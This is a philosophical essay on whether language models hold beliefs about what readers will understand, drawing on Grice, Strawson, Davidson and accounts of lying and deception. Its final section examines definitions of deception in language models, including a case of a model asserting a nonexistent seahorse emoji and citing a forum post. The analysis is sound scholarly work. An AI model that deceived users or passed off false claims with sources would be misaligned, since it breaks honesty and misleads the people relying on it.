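# Do language models have beliefs about what their audience will understand? The philosophical claims and the tests

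## What it is to have a belief about what an audience will believe

People usually choose their words for a particular person, based on beliefs about how that person will interpret the words. Philosophers of language have given such beliefs a large role. Paul Grice argued in 1957 that a speaker who means something by an utterance intends it to affect a hearer's mind, and some accounts of asserting, lying and deceiving require similar intentions. If language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have no beliefs about what their readers will come to believe, then on these accounts they cannot mean anything, assert anything or lie.

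Suppose a doctor has just read that a patient's lymph nodes contain cancer cells. Doctors customarily call such nodes "positive", but she expects the patient to hear that as good news, so she tells him instead that the cancer has spread to his lymph nodes. Her worry is reasonable. In *Accuracy in Patient Understanding of Common Medical Phrases*, Gotlieb, Praska and colleagues (2022) asked 215 adults without medical training at the Minnesota State Fair what "Your nodes are positive" meant, and a third failed to pick the answer that the cancer had spread. Yet 96% understood that a negative result on a cancer screening test meant no cancer. A general assumption that patients confuse "positive" and "negative" would therefore mislead the doctor, and she needs a belief about how this patient will understand this phrase.

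### The orders of belief

Several of the doctor's beliefs affect her choice of words. She believes that the cancer has spread, which is a belief about the world that she would hold even if she never had to tell anyone. She also believes that the patient has no medical training; with another patient, she might believe that he is eight years old. These are beliefs about the hearer, but they concern plain facts about him, like his height or address.

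The doctor believes that if she says "positive", the patient will think the cancer has not spread. Philosophers call this a second-order belief because it is about another belief. It is also a prediction, since the patient does not have that belief yet and will not form it if she chooses her words well.

She may also believe that he will think *she* believes the cancer has not spread. This is a third-order belief, a belief about someone's belief about a belief. With a trusting patient it adds little, since he will believe whatever he thinks she believes. But suppose he has already read the laboratory report at home and understood it. If she says "positive" in a cheerful tone, he may wrongly conclude that she has misread the result. If she considered only his belief about the cancer, which is correct, she would not notice that he is mistaken about what she believes.

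Philosophers and designers of psychological tests count orders of belief differently. Philosophers start counting with the believer's own belief. *Animal Minds* (1998), a dissertation on whether creatures without language can have second-order beliefs, uses the term for beliefs about one's own beliefs or those of others. Test designers mostly count the mental states that someone must attribute in order to answer a question. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such tests, illustrates this with the well-known story in which Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away. "Where will Sally look for her marble?" is a first-order question, and "Where does Anne think Sally will look for her marble?" is a second-order question. Anyone who answers the first question from an understanding of Sally's mind already has a belief about Sally's belief,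 which a philosopher would call second-order.

Applied to the doctor, the two counts line up like this:

| What the doctor believes | Order of the belief | Question that would test for it | Order of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cancer has spread | First | Has the cancer spread? | Zeroth |
| The patient has no medical training | First | Does he have medical training? | Zeroth |
| He will believe that it has not spread | Second | What will he believe about the cancer? | First |
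| He will believe that she believes it has not spread | Third | What will he think she believes? | Second |

The confusion goes away if we specify whether each order describes a question or a belief. Answering a first-order *question* requires a second-order *belief*, and answering a second-order question requires a third-order belief.

Some test designers count orders as the philosophers do. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) count the mental state of the person or model taking the test as the first order, and they warn that other researchers start at zero. In the journal version, Street and colleagues (2026) call "I think you believe" second-order and say that people normally manage it at age four or five. They say most adults can reach at least the fifth order. Under the more common way of counting orders in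 test questions, these abilities would be first-order and fourth-order. Results reported "at the fourth order" in two papers can therefore differ by one layer of mental states.

Even a correct count of a question's layers of belief can overstate how much thinking the question takes. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone asking where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks a cake is. If all four watched the cake's last move, and all knew that the others were watching, the answer is where the cake went. The paper defines a question's effective order as the number of distinct events that settle its successive layers of belief. Here that number is one, although the wording has four layers. The doctor's case can be just as simple. If she and the patient read a plainly worded result together on her screen, she can say what he thinks she believes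 by repeating the result. The word "positive" makes a better example because it gives the patient a belief that differs from hers.

### What a language model is, and whom it addresses

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) describes the usual design, the transformer. The program splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention updates each token's list with information from that token and the ones before it, so the numbers for "positive" can reflect that the text is about lymph nodes. The program uses the last token's final list to compute a probability for every candidate next token. It then picks a likely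 one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Developers train language models in two phases. In the first, they give the model the beginnings of existing texts, compare its predictions with what came next, and adjust its internal parameters, called weights, to improve the predictions. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that this phase directly rewards plausible continuations, not truth or a picture of the world. They also argue that representing the world may be an efficient way to find plausible continuations. The same could be true of representing readers, since people wrote much of the training text with readers in mind. In the second phase, humans or other AI systems rate the model's replies, and developers train it to produce the kind that gets high ratings, which turns a text predictor into a system that converses.

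A speaker's audience is whoever the speaker takes to be hearing or reading the utterance. For a chatbot, that is normally the user. But if the doctor asks a chatbot to draft her message to the patient, the audience of the draft is the patient, even though the doctor is the user and would understand "positive" perfectly well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, note that the reader of a model's text may not be the person who wrote the prompt. They also consider a model that receives random prompts, which express nobody's intentions. The audience can also be another model working on the same task, or an evaluator rating or testing the model's replies, and a reply that suits an evaluator with a list of correct answers may not suit a frightened patient.

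The people who read a text may not be its audience. Gotlieb and colleagues asked 215 fairgoers to imagine finding a doctor's concern about an "occult infection" in their own medical record. Only four knew that this meant a hidden infection, and more than four thought it had something to do with a curse. A doctor who writes such a note for colleagues has not misjudged the patient's understanding, because she was not writing for the patient and had no belief about what the patient would understand.

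### Suiting a type of reader and representing this one

A speaker can adapt to an audience without any belief about what the audience will believe. Suppose the doctor followed a rule against using technical terms with lay people. The rule would exclude "febrile", which only 9% of Gotlieb and colleagues' respondents understood. It would allow "positive" and "impressive", since both are everyday words. Yet only 21% of the respondents realised that "impressive" findings on an X-ray are generally bad news. Gotlieb and colleagues suggest that clinicians may not recognise such words as jargon. The rule covers types of audience and types of word, but not the conclusion the audience will draw.

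In their survey, respondents' age, gender and education did not predict understanding very well either. They tested 39 associations between one of these traits and understanding of a particular phrase, and seven were statistically significant. Asking readers whether they understand is not always reliable. *Effect of a Clear Communication Training on Medical Residents' Use of Jargon*, a study of doctors' written messages, cites research in which patients did not adequately understand medical terms even when they reported knowing them.

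A generalisation, such as that lay people tend to take "positive" as good news, falls between the bare rule and a belief about one patient. It already has the content of a second-order belief, though it is about a class of people. To represent what *this* patient will understand, the doctor has to draw on what the patient has seen, heard and said. If the patient mentioned earlier that his sister's nodes were positive and that she died within the year, the doctor can use "positive" with him, even though his age and schooling have not changed.

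A language model's weights normally stay fixed during a conversation, so they can hold habits of style and general information about lay readers, but nothing the model first learns about a reader in that conversation. That information has to be in its activations, the temporary patterns of numbers it computes from the text it is given. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly distinguish standing representations, which are stored in the weights, from passing ones, which occur in the activations. A model trained on thousands of patient leaflets could learn their gentle, plain style without representing anything about its current reader, and its prose alone would not show this.

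### Two accounts of having a belief

Whether a model has any belief about its audience depends on what it takes to have a belief, and philosophers disagree about that. Interpretationism and representationalism are two of the most prominent approaches.

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if, and only if, the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Daniel Dennett is the best-known defender of this kind of view. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) introduced the idea of a system whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. *True Believers* (1981) sets out the procedure. One treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and its purpose, works out what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds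 that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". The strategy also works for systems that make mistakes, because Dennett holds that false beliefs mostly grow out of true ones. The patient fits this pattern, since he rightly believes that the doctor said "positive" and that in ordinary talk the word usually goes with good news.

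Lederman and Mahowald give three criteria for a good explanation, which keep this view from attributing beliefs to everything. The explanation must predict accurately, it must do so across a wide range of circumstances that can be specified independently, and its predictions must be easy to derive. Explaining an apple's fall by its desire to reach the ground fails this test, because nobody can say beforehand when the apple will want to fall. People can also be wrong about how good an explanation is. Someone might talk for an hour with ELIZA, an early chatbot, and conclude that it has beliefs, but the hypothesis that it works from a lookup table predicts its mistakes better.

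An interpretationist would therefore look for a range of behaviour from a language model. Avoiding "positive" once, in a message to a patient, is weak evidence. If the model believes that this patient will take the word as good news, it should also explain the word when he has to see it on a form, correct him when he writes back with relief, and stop avoiding the word once it learns that he is a retired pathologist. If the hypothesis that the model copies the style of patient leaflets predicts all this equally well and as easily, attributing the belief adds nothing. The same standard applies to attributing higher-order beliefs. Dennett is willing to say that a chess computer declines to take a knight because it knows that it would then lose its rook. Adding that it believes its opponent has also noticed the danger is justified only if this predicts moves that the simpler description misses.

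We can also infer a speaker's beliefs from her behaviour only by considering her desires. An honest doctor who believes that a patient will take "positive" to mean good news will avoid the word, but a doctor with the same second-order belief who wants to hide the bad news will choose it. An interpretationist therefore has to work out together what the speaker wants and what she believes about the hearer.

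Instability is a more serious problem for language models. Small changes in a prompt can greatly change their behaviour, and Goldstein and Levinstein think this may be the gravest threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. One reply they consider is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs. That reply works fairly well for beliefs about an audience, which only need to last as long as the consultation, but it doesn't help with instability within a conversation. If the model warned the patient about "positive" and then, after a trivial rewording of his question, used the word as though he had understood it all along, the case that it had a belief about him would be weak.

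Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that a system believes the patient will misunderstand only if it has an internal state that represents this and plays the right causal part in what the system does. Dennett compares the general idea to having a virus, where infection is an internal fact and behaviour is only a symptom of it. In a language model, the evidence would be a pattern of activations that varies with what the reader will believe, even when the medical facts and the type of reader stay the same. Researchers search for such patterns with probes, which are small programs trained to read a feature off a model's activations. A pattern that a probe can read but that makes no difference to the model's words would carry information about the reader without being a belief, so a representationalist would also want to see the wording change when someone alters the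 pattern.

A model that handled every patient perfectly, though nobody could find a state in it representing the patients' beliefs, would satisfy an interpretationist but not yet a representationalist. Goldstein and Levinstein think the representationalist's question is the easier one to settle for language models, because researchers can inspect every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a brain. They judge that models do represent the world, but that it remains open whether those representations guide behaviour steadily enough to count as beliefs.

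Neither account requires a believer to be conscious. Lederman and Mahowald say this explicitly about interpretationism, on which spiders and fish may well have beliefs. Representationalists ask what a state represents and what it causes, not whether it is conscious. Some philosophers hold that representation itself depends on conscious experience, but Goldstein and Levinstein set these theories aside because they think it is hard to tell whether an AI system could have the required kind of experience.

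## Meaning something by an utterance

The doctor's beliefs about her patient help her choose her words well, but Grice gave such beliefs a larger role. He held that a speaker who didn't intend to affect anyone's mind would not mean anything by her words, however well she chose them.

### Grice's three intentions

*Meaning* (Grice, 1957) begins by separating two uses of the verb "to mean". If a patient's spots mean measles, the patient has measles. But three rings on a bus's bell can mean that the bus is full even when the conductor has made a mistake and there are seats left. Grice calls the first natural meaning and the second nonnatural meaning. He wants to explain what it is for someone to mean something by the rings, which philosophers now call speaker meaning to distinguish it from what words mean by convention.

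Grice argues that to mean something by an utterance, a speaker must intend her audience to recognise the intention behind it. Intending to make them believe something is not enough. In his example, a man leaves B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will think B did it. The man intends to produce a belief, but he has not told the detective anything or meant by the handkerchief that B is the murderer. His plan works only if the detective doesn't realise what he is doing.

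An open intention to make someone believe something is not enough for meaning either. Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a dish. He intends her to believe that John is dead, and he is happy for her to see that he intends it. Grice thinks that Herod has openly and deliberately let her know that John is dead, but has not told her. The head would convince her whatever she thought about Herod's intentions.

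Grice compares a photograph with a drawing. If someone shows Mr X a photograph of his wife being too familiar with another man, Mr X will grow suspicious, just as he would have if he had found the photograph by accident. A drawing of the same scene will make him suspicious only if he takes it as an attempt to inform him, and not as a doodle or a work of art. Grice concludes that the person who shows the drawing means something by it and the person who shows the photograph does not.

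For utterances that inform, this gives three conditions. A speaker means something by an utterance if she intends

1. the audience to form a certain belief,
2. the audience to recognise that she intends this, and
3. this recognition to be part of the audience's reason for forming the belief.

A speaker means whatever she intends her audience to believe. When a doctor tells her patient that the cancer has spread, he cannot check it for himself. He believes it because he sees that she intends him to, and because he trusts her to know and to be honest. If he could read a scan and she simply held one up, he could believe it without relying on her intention, just as Salome could see that John the Baptist was dead when Herod showed her his head.

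With requests, the intended effect is an action. A policeman who waves a car down means something by the wave, because it stops the car by getting the driver to recognise what he wants. He could also stop the car by standing in its way, but that would not rely on the driver's recognition. Grice also insists that the recognition must be a reason for the effect, and not just a cause of it. He imagines a man who blushes whenever he recognises a certain grunt and the intention to make him blush. Grice thinks the grunt would not mean anything, because the man cannot control his blushing and so cannot blush for a reason.

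Grice says that speakers sometimes plan an utterance explicitly, but he denies that complicated psychological events accompany all our talk.

### Strawson's counterexample and the regress

Strawson (1964), in *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts*, describes someone who satisfies all three conditions without trying to communicate. He gives the case only in outline, so some details are added here to make it easier to follow. Sam knows that the house Ann is about to buy has mice, and he wants her to believe it. He scatters droppings in the kitchen while she watches through the window. He knows that she is watching, but he also knows that she does not realise he knows.

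Ann saw Sam put the droppings there, so she will not take them as genuine evidence of mice. But she will work out that he intends her to believe there are mice. She thinks he would not want her to believe this unless he knew it was true, so she will believe it. Sam foresees this reasoning and intends her to go through it. He therefore intends her to form the belief, to recognise that intention, and to treat it as a reason for believing. Yet Ann thinks she has caught Sam planting evidence, and does not think he is telling her anything.

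To fix this, Strawson adds a fourth condition, that the speaker must also intend the audience to recognise the second intention. Sam fails this condition because he wants Ann to think she has found him out. Strawson calls the addition necessary but leaves open whether it is sufficient.

Stephen Schiffer argued in 1972 that a fifth condition was needed, and he saw that the same problem would recur. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* explains, whatever the conditions, someone can describe a speaker who meets them all but hides an intention one level further up. If every such case required another condition, nobody could mean anything without infinitely many levels of intention.

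Grice considered stopping the series where the intentions become too complicated for anyone to have. But he could not say where that point lies, and it would depend on how clever people happen to be, whereas he wanted an account of what communication is. He preferred to rule out hidden intentions directly by requiring that a speaker not intend to deceive the audience about the intentions that the analysis lists. This requires no extra beliefs, since a speaker can comply just by not planning such a deception. Kent Bach and Robert Harnish objected that excluding this sort of deception seems arbitrary when the analysis allows ordinary lying.

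Schiffer proposed instead that a speaker intends to make her intention mutual knowledge, which Sam does not. Two people who face each other across a table with a candle on it both know that the candle is there. Each also knows that the other knows, knows that the other knows that they know, and so on without end. Grice worried that this brought the regress back. Schiffer thought the series harmless, because someone who knows that Berlin is in Germany arguably also knows that she knows it, and so on, without any effort. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson doubted that a finite mind could hold so much knowledge. They required only that both people be able to infer what the speaker is doing, whether or not they ever do.

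These last two proposals could reduce how much a speaker has to believe. If the further levels are only inferences that people could draw if needed, a speaker can satisfy the analysis with a few actual beliefs about her audience. But on Grice's original conditions, she still seems to need some.

### From intentions to beliefs about an audience

Grice himself connects the intentions with a belief. A speaker who intends the audience's recognition to play a part, he writes, assumes that there is some chance that it will. She also does not think the audience certain to form the belief whether or not they recognise her intention. With this assumption, we can turn his analysis into an argument about what every speaker must believe:

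1. A speaker who means something by an utterance intends an audience to form a belief, partly because the audience recognises that intention.
2. Nobody can intend an effect that they think impossible.
3. Anyone who intends an effect has some view about whether it can come about.
4. So a speaker who means something believes that there is some chance of the audience forming the belief in this way.
5. This is a belief about what someone else may come to believe.
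6. So nobody can mean anything by an utterance without beliefs about the beliefs of an audience.

The argument needs premise 3 because premise 2 alone does not show that a speaker must have any beliefs. A stone has no beliefs, so it does not think any effect impossible. Premise 3 is plausible for deliberate plans, since someone who tries a key in a lock thinks that it may fit. The premise is less obvious for habits, such as saying "morning" to a neighbour. A defender could reply that even a speaker who never weighs her chances must be able to think of her audience as believing something in order to intend that they believe it.

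The conditions differ in how complicated a belief they call for. Counting intentions as layers in the same way as beliefs, and including the doctor's own belief as the first layer, we get the following:

| Condition | What the doctor must believe | Order of the belief |
|---|---|---|
| First | He may come to believe that the cancer has spread | Second |
| Second | He may recognise that she intends him to believe it | Fourth |
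| Third | He may believe it partly because he recognises that she intends him to | Fourth |
| Strawson's addition | He may recognise that she intends him to recognise that she intends him to believe it | Sixth |

The third condition adds no layer, because it only connects two of the patient's mental states that the doctor already has to think about. Each condition of Strawson's kind adds two layers. Requests are simpler, because the policeman's first intention, that the driver should stop, requires only a belief about what the driver may do. His second intention requires a third-order belief, that the driver may recognise that the policeman intends him to stop.

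Premise 1 has attracted most of the objections. A student who tells an examiner that the Battle of Waterloo took place in 1815 does not intend to make the examiner believe it, since the examiner already knows it. Grice later revised the analysis so that the student intends the examiner to think that the *student* believes it. This revision handles such cases but adds a layer to every order in the table. Reminders raise a similar problem. Someone who says "Her name is Rose" to a friend who has forgotten does not produce a new belief, and the friend may remember without thinking about the speaker's intentions.

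A railway employee who announces, as part of her job, that the next London train leaves at four may not care whether anyone believes it. Passengers would still take her to have told them the time. Schiffer answers that such cases involve meaning in an extended sense, which depends on the standard cases where speakers do have the intentions. William Alston doubted that this reply works. The employee may still have beliefs about her passengers, but if she can mean something without intending to affect them, the argument is no longer a reason to think she needs those beliefs.

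Recanati (1986), in *On Defining Communicative Intentions*, objects that a speaker can assert something that she and her hearer both know is false, even when each knows that the other knows this. She does not then intend him to believe it, or even to think that she believes it. Recanati suggests that she intends to give him a reason to think that the usual conditions for an assertion hold, for example that she knows that what she says is true and wants to share it. She may expect him to dismiss that reason. This requirement is weaker than Grice's, but a speaker who meets it still has to think of her hearer as someone who can have reasons for believing things.

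A more recent counterexample, from Pavese and Radulescu's *Meaning without Gricean Intentions*, is set in a country where priests and ordinary citizens speak different languages and may not learn each other's. A citizen who has secretly learned the priests' language robs a monastery, gets lost in the dark and hears someone coming. He utters a string of sounds that asks the way into the library in the priests' language and the way to the chapel in his own. Both buildings are near his escape route, so either answer will do. Pavese and Radulescu argue that if the stranger is a priest, the thief has asked about the library, even though he did not intend to ask about the library in particular. He also does not want the stranger to recognise his actual intention.

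If their verdict is right, speakers can mean something without the specific intentions Grice describes. But the thief is a poor example of meaning something without beliefs about an audience, because his plan depends on what he expects a priest or a citizen to understand.

### Davidson's stronger claim

Donald Davidson argued in *Thought and Talk* (1975) that a creature without the concept of belief has no beliefs. If so, nobody could have beliefs about the world without being able to think about the beliefs of others. *Some More Thoughts About Thought and Talk* (2002) separates two premises in his argument, that a believer must have the concept of belief and that nobody can have that concept without interpreting what others say. Together they imply that animals without language have no beliefs.

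Davidson supports the first premise by appealing to the possibility of error. To believe something is to take it to be true, which is different from its being true. Davidson thinks that a creature who could not understand this difference would only be responding to its surroundings, not really taking anything to be true. Understanding the difference means understanding that one's belief may be mistaken, which requires the concept of belief. He later illustrated the point with a man who is surprised to find no coins in his pocket. In being surprised, the man stops believing that the coins are there and also realises that his belief was false.

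Davidson supports the second premise by arguing that we get the contrast between true and false belief only by interpreting other people. When someone holds a sentence to be true and we think it is false, we need the idea of a mistaken belief to make sense of what they say.

The main objection is that having a false belief is different from knowing that one has it. A dog may dig where it expects a bone, find nothing and try the next flower bed. It seems to have been wrong and changed its mind, and we need not suppose that it thought about its earlier belief. Davidson would answer that this describes only a change in the dog's behaviour. That answer is hard to reconcile with his interpretationism. Roskies points out in *Davidson on Believers* that Davidson would ascribe beliefs to a silent person based on what she does, and that animals also do a great deal that beliefs and desires explain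 well.

Roskies adds that the argument depends on an ambiguity in "the concept of belief". The phrase might refer to the understanding that psychologists look for in false-belief tests, to a general ability to attribute mental states, or only to a grasp that the world is independent of how one takes it to be. As the concept becomes more demanding, it becomes less plausible that every believer has it, but more plausible that only speakers of a language can have it. Roskies argues that on each consistent reading one of the premises is false. They can all be true only if the phrase changes its meaning between premises, and then the conclusion does not follow.

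Davidson's claim would also be a problem for Grice, who hoped to explain what words mean by the intentions of the people who use them. If no one can believe or intend anything before they have a language, those intentions cannot have come before language. If Davidson is wrong, they may have come first, but then someone could also have many beliefs about the world and none about what anyone else believes.

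### The objection from children

Small children seem to mean things without having the beliefs that the argument requires. A two-year-old who points out of the window and says "doggy" to her father appears to be telling him something. Yet most children do not pass the standard false-belief tests until they are about three and a half or four. Three claims conflict: that meaning something requires beliefs about an audience's beliefs, that having such beliefs requires understanding that beliefs can be false, and that two-year-olds mean things but do not yet understand this.

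Higher-order mental states make the problem worse. In *Gricean Communication and Cognitive Development*, Moore describes Sperber's account of a speaker who points to a patch of ground to tell a hearer that there are tubers there. The hearer must grasp that she intends him to believe that she intends him to believe that there are tubers. That is four nested mental states, or five including his own. In one experiment that Moore cites, children aged ten and eleven did no better than chance at keeping track of four. If understanding pointing required this ability, most primary school children would be unable to do it.

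Evidence also suggests that language helps children understand minds, although Grice's account seems to require that understanding to come first. Deaf children of hearing parents often learn words such as "think" and "know" late, and they are also late to reason about what others think. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they reason better about this once they learn the words, even on tasks that involve little language.

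One reply is that infants understand more than the standard tests reveal. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when a woman reached for the place where a toy really was, even though she didn't know it had moved there. The infants seemed to expect her to act on her false belief. Psychologists still disagree about what such results show. Even on the most generous interpretation, the infants had a belief about where someone thought a toy was. This is the second-order belief that Grice's first condition calls for, not the fourth-order belief that goes with his second.

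Another reply is that Grice meant his account as a rational explanation of what communicators do, not as a description of what happens in their heads. Bart Geurts and Paula Rubio-Fernandez make this more precise by distinguishing the task a system performs from the steps it takes to perform it. One program might compute 2*x*² by squaring *x* and doubling the result, while another gets the same output by adding *x* to itself and multiplying the sum by *x*. Similarly, a child might respond to speakers in line with Grice's analysis through a process that involves no nested thoughts.

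This removes the objection that we never notice ourselves reasoning in Grice's way, but it also makes it harder to use his analysis to show that speakers have the beliefs. An interpretationist may attribute them to anyone whose behaviour fits the pattern well enough, but a representationalist will want to know whether any state in the child represents what her father believes.

### Less demanding accounts

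Moore keeps most of Grice's structure and argues that it requires much less thought than people supposed. The intended response need not be a belief. A speaker can inform her audience by intending them to look at something or attend to it. Orang-utans and bonobos have pointed out a hidden tool to an experimenter who needed it to get them food. Chimpanzees keep track of what others have seen, since low-ranking ones prefer food that a dominant animal has not noticed. Neither ability requires understanding that beliefs can be false.

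Grice's second condition is harder to simplify, because it seems to involve a thought about a thought. Moore imagines an early human who has found a promising place to dig, while her companion, some way off, has the digging stick. If she points when he is not looking, nothing happens. If she jumps up and down, he may see that she wants something but not what. So she first catches his eye and then points. Moore argues that by deliberately drawing his attention to the gesture, she intends him to recognise that she wants a response, which is what the second condition requires.

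The companion can interpret the two acts one at a time. He has to grasp that she intends him to attend to her gesture, and then that she intends him to look at the ground. Neither thought is nested inside the other, and neither is about a belief. Moore also suggests how such a communicator might reveal what she understands. She would try harder to get her audience's attention if he had not seen the gesture, and try a different gesture if he had seen it but misunderstood.

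Moore follows Stephen Neale in replacing Grice's third condition with a ban on deceptive intentions. Herod meets the remaining conditions, so on this version we would have to accept that he meant that John was dead. Some philosophers are willing to accept this. Sperber and Wilson, for example, see no sharp distinction between showing something and telling it.

There is also a limit to what people can communicate by directing each other's attention. The two-year-old's father can look out of the window and see the dog, but the doctor's patient cannot look at the spread of his cancer. The doctor has to change what he believes about something he can't see, and it is hard to describe that intention without mentioning belief. Moore allows that some utterances, including deceptive ones, may require the concept of belief. If he is right that others do not, the conclusion of the numbered argument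 is false as a claim about all meaning, though it may still hold for much of what adults tell each other.

Mitchell Green and Dorit Bar-On start from expression. In Moore's description of their work, a person's gaze, face, posture and tone of voice can let others know her state of mind directly, without inference. A child can see that her father is frightened without considering what he intends her to believe. Bar-On thinks the inferences in Grice's account would be too difficult for developing minds, and that expressive behaviour is a simpler starting point for communication.

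This explains how creatures could share a good deal about their feelings before they could reason about one another's beliefs, but it explains less about nonnatural meaning. Grice treats a spontaneous frown as a natural sign of displeasure, much as spots are a sign of measles. He thinks a deliberate frown can convey displeasure only if the onlooker thinks it is intended to. The doctor's face may also show that she has bad news, but not what the news is. An expressive account would also have to explain how words came to carry such details.

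Millikan (1998), in *Proper Function and Convention in Speech Acts*, objects to the whole Gricean theory of communication. She explains meaning by what she calls the proper function of a word or grammatical form, which is the effect that explains why people keep using it and responding to it. The function of "dog" is to draw attention to facts about dogs, and people keep using the word because it often does. The function of the indicative mood is to produce true beliefs, and that of the imperative is to get people to comply.

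On this account, the two-year-old can say something about a dog because she is using a word with the right history. Her father normally comes to believe that there is a dog outside without representing her intentions at all. Millikan does not deny that speakers could work out such intentions if asked. She argues that a thought someone could have, but does not use, plays no part in causing what they say or how they understand it. In later work she allowed that some inference may underlie what feels like automatic understanding. Her account is still incompatible with premise 1 of the argument, since it allows a speaker to produce a meaningful sentence without intending her audience to recognise anything.

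Millikan's account fits improvised communication less well. Sperber and Wilson describe a woman who, when someone asks how she is feeling, takes a bottle of aspirin out of her handbag. Her questioner understands at once that she is unwell, but no established practice of answering this way could give the gesture its function, so he has to work out why she is showing him the bottle. Millikan can accept this, because she thinks people do reason about intentions as Grice described when they hold back their automatic responses or exploit them for some special purpose. She and Grice's followers disagree about how much of ordinary conversation requires such reasoning.

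## Lying, deceiving, irony and pretence

If any kind of speech requires beliefs about an audience, lying should, because a liar normally wants someone to believe her. Grice's critics could point to speakers who mean something without trying to convince anyone, but lying gives their argument less support.

### Lying

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition: to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it is true. Suppose the doctor tells her patient his scan was clear when she knows it showed a tumour. She cannot intend him to believe this unless she thinks he might believe it, so by the reasoning we applied to Grice's first condition, she needs a second-order belief.

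A statement can be a lie even if the hearer does not believe it, and even if it is true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his captors that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade turns out to be in the cemetery. On the traditional definition, the prisoner lied, although what he said happened to be true.

Bernard Williams thought that a liar could instead intend the hearer to think that the liar believes the statement. For example, a crime boss who suspects that one of his men is a police informant might tell him, "There are no informants in my organization." The boss can't expect an informant to believe that, but he wants the man to think that his boss believes it. He needs a third-order belief to do this, and he is lying on Williams's definition but not on the traditional one.

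Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan require even more of a liar, who must think that the circumstances justify her hearer in believing that she intends him to believe that she believes what she says. That is a fifth-order belief, and it would be surprising if every child who lies about eating biscuits had one.

Bald-faced lies cast doubt on whether a liar needs any of these beliefs. Thomas Carson describes a student who cheated on an exam. The dean knows that the student cheated, and the student knows that the dean knows. But the dean only punishes students who confess, so the student denies it. The student doesn't intend the dean to believe the denial, or to think that the student believes it. On the traditional definition and on Williams's, the student is not lying, which most people would probably find strange.

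Roy Sorensen avoids this result by defining lying as "just asserting what one does not believe". The student then needs only the first-order belief that he cheated. His beliefs about the dean only explain why he does not hope to convince the dean, and he would still be lying if he had never wondered what the dean thought. Eriksson (2009) gives this view some support in *Straight talk*, suggesting that conventions may let a speaker express a belief without intending to indicate to anyone that she has it, much as someone who says "Thanks" can express gratitude without feeling any. Eriksson finds the idea plausible but admits it is controversial.

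Other philosophers who count the student as a liar weaken the requirement slightly less. Carson says that a liar guarantees the truth of her statement. Andreas Stokke says that a liar proposes to make her statement common ground, which is what both parties accept for the purposes of the conversation and take each other to accept. On Stokke's view, the student wants both himself and the dean to proceed as though he were innocent, so he needs some idea of what the dean will accept in the conversation, but not of what the dean will believe.

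Critics reply that nobody can guarantee or propose something that both parties know to be false. Carson himself accepts that a guarantee makes no sense unless the speaker is inviting someone to believe her. Jennifer Lackey tries to keep the link between lying and deception by counting concealing information as deceptive, but the student seems to conceal nothing from a dean who already knows the truth. If the student is lying, as he seems to be, then not every lie requires a belief about what the hearer will believe. Most lies still do, because most liars hope to get away with it by convincing someone.

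Children begin to lie at about three, a little before most of them pass false-belief tests, according to *Why Pragmatics and Theory of Mind Do Not (Completely) Overlap*. A three-year-old who denies breaking a vase may want her father to stop being angry and have no view about what he will believe. But she may also have such a view and fail the tests because they are harder than lying.

### Deceiving

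A doctor can lie to a patient who doesn't believe her, but she has not deceived him unless he ends up with a false belief. The traditional definition of deceiving is intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Someone can deceive a thief without saying anything, by packing a bag so that he will think the house is about to be empty. A woman can also deceive her boyfriend by telling the truth. If he asks whether she has seen her ex this week, she can answer that the ex has been ill for a fortnight and not mention that she went out with the ex last night. In each case the deceiver intends someone to form a belief, so she needs a second-order belief.

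Chisholm and Feehan also allowed for unintentional deception. Someone might announce a talk on "Lewis", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and a listener might expect to hear about C. S. Lewis. In Chisholm and Feehan's usage, she has deceived him even if she had no belief about what he would think. Many philosophers prefer to say that she misled him.

Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, defines the capacity to deceive as, at a minimum, the ability to produce false beliefs in others to achieve one's own goals. Deceivers can differ in, among other things, their skill and their awareness of their situation. Thormann points out in a 2026 draft, *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, that Dung attributes goals to a system whenever doing so helps to explain and predict its behaviour. An opossum that plays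 dead can therefore count as a deceiver. The predator's mistake helps the opossum to survive, even if playing dead is a reflex and the opossum has no thoughts about the predator.

Thormann objects that such definitions do not reliably separate deception from error. In one example, Mary's phone wrongly shows that it is Tuesday, so she tells John to hurry to their Tuesday seminar. He laughs at her for not knowing the days of the week. She hates it when he belittles her, so she shows him the phone, which convinces him that it is Tuesday. His false belief serves her goal of not being mocked, but she has only made a mistake.

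In Thormann's parallel case, a language model has picked up the claim from internet forums that there is a seahorse emoji. It tells a user so and, when asked for a source, links to one of the forum posts. If the model's goal is to please users, convincing this one helps, but the model is only passing on something it represents as true. As Thormann acknowledges, Dung accepts that beliefs matter more than goals when a system has beliefs. They disagree mainly about what to say when a system's beliefs are in dispute.

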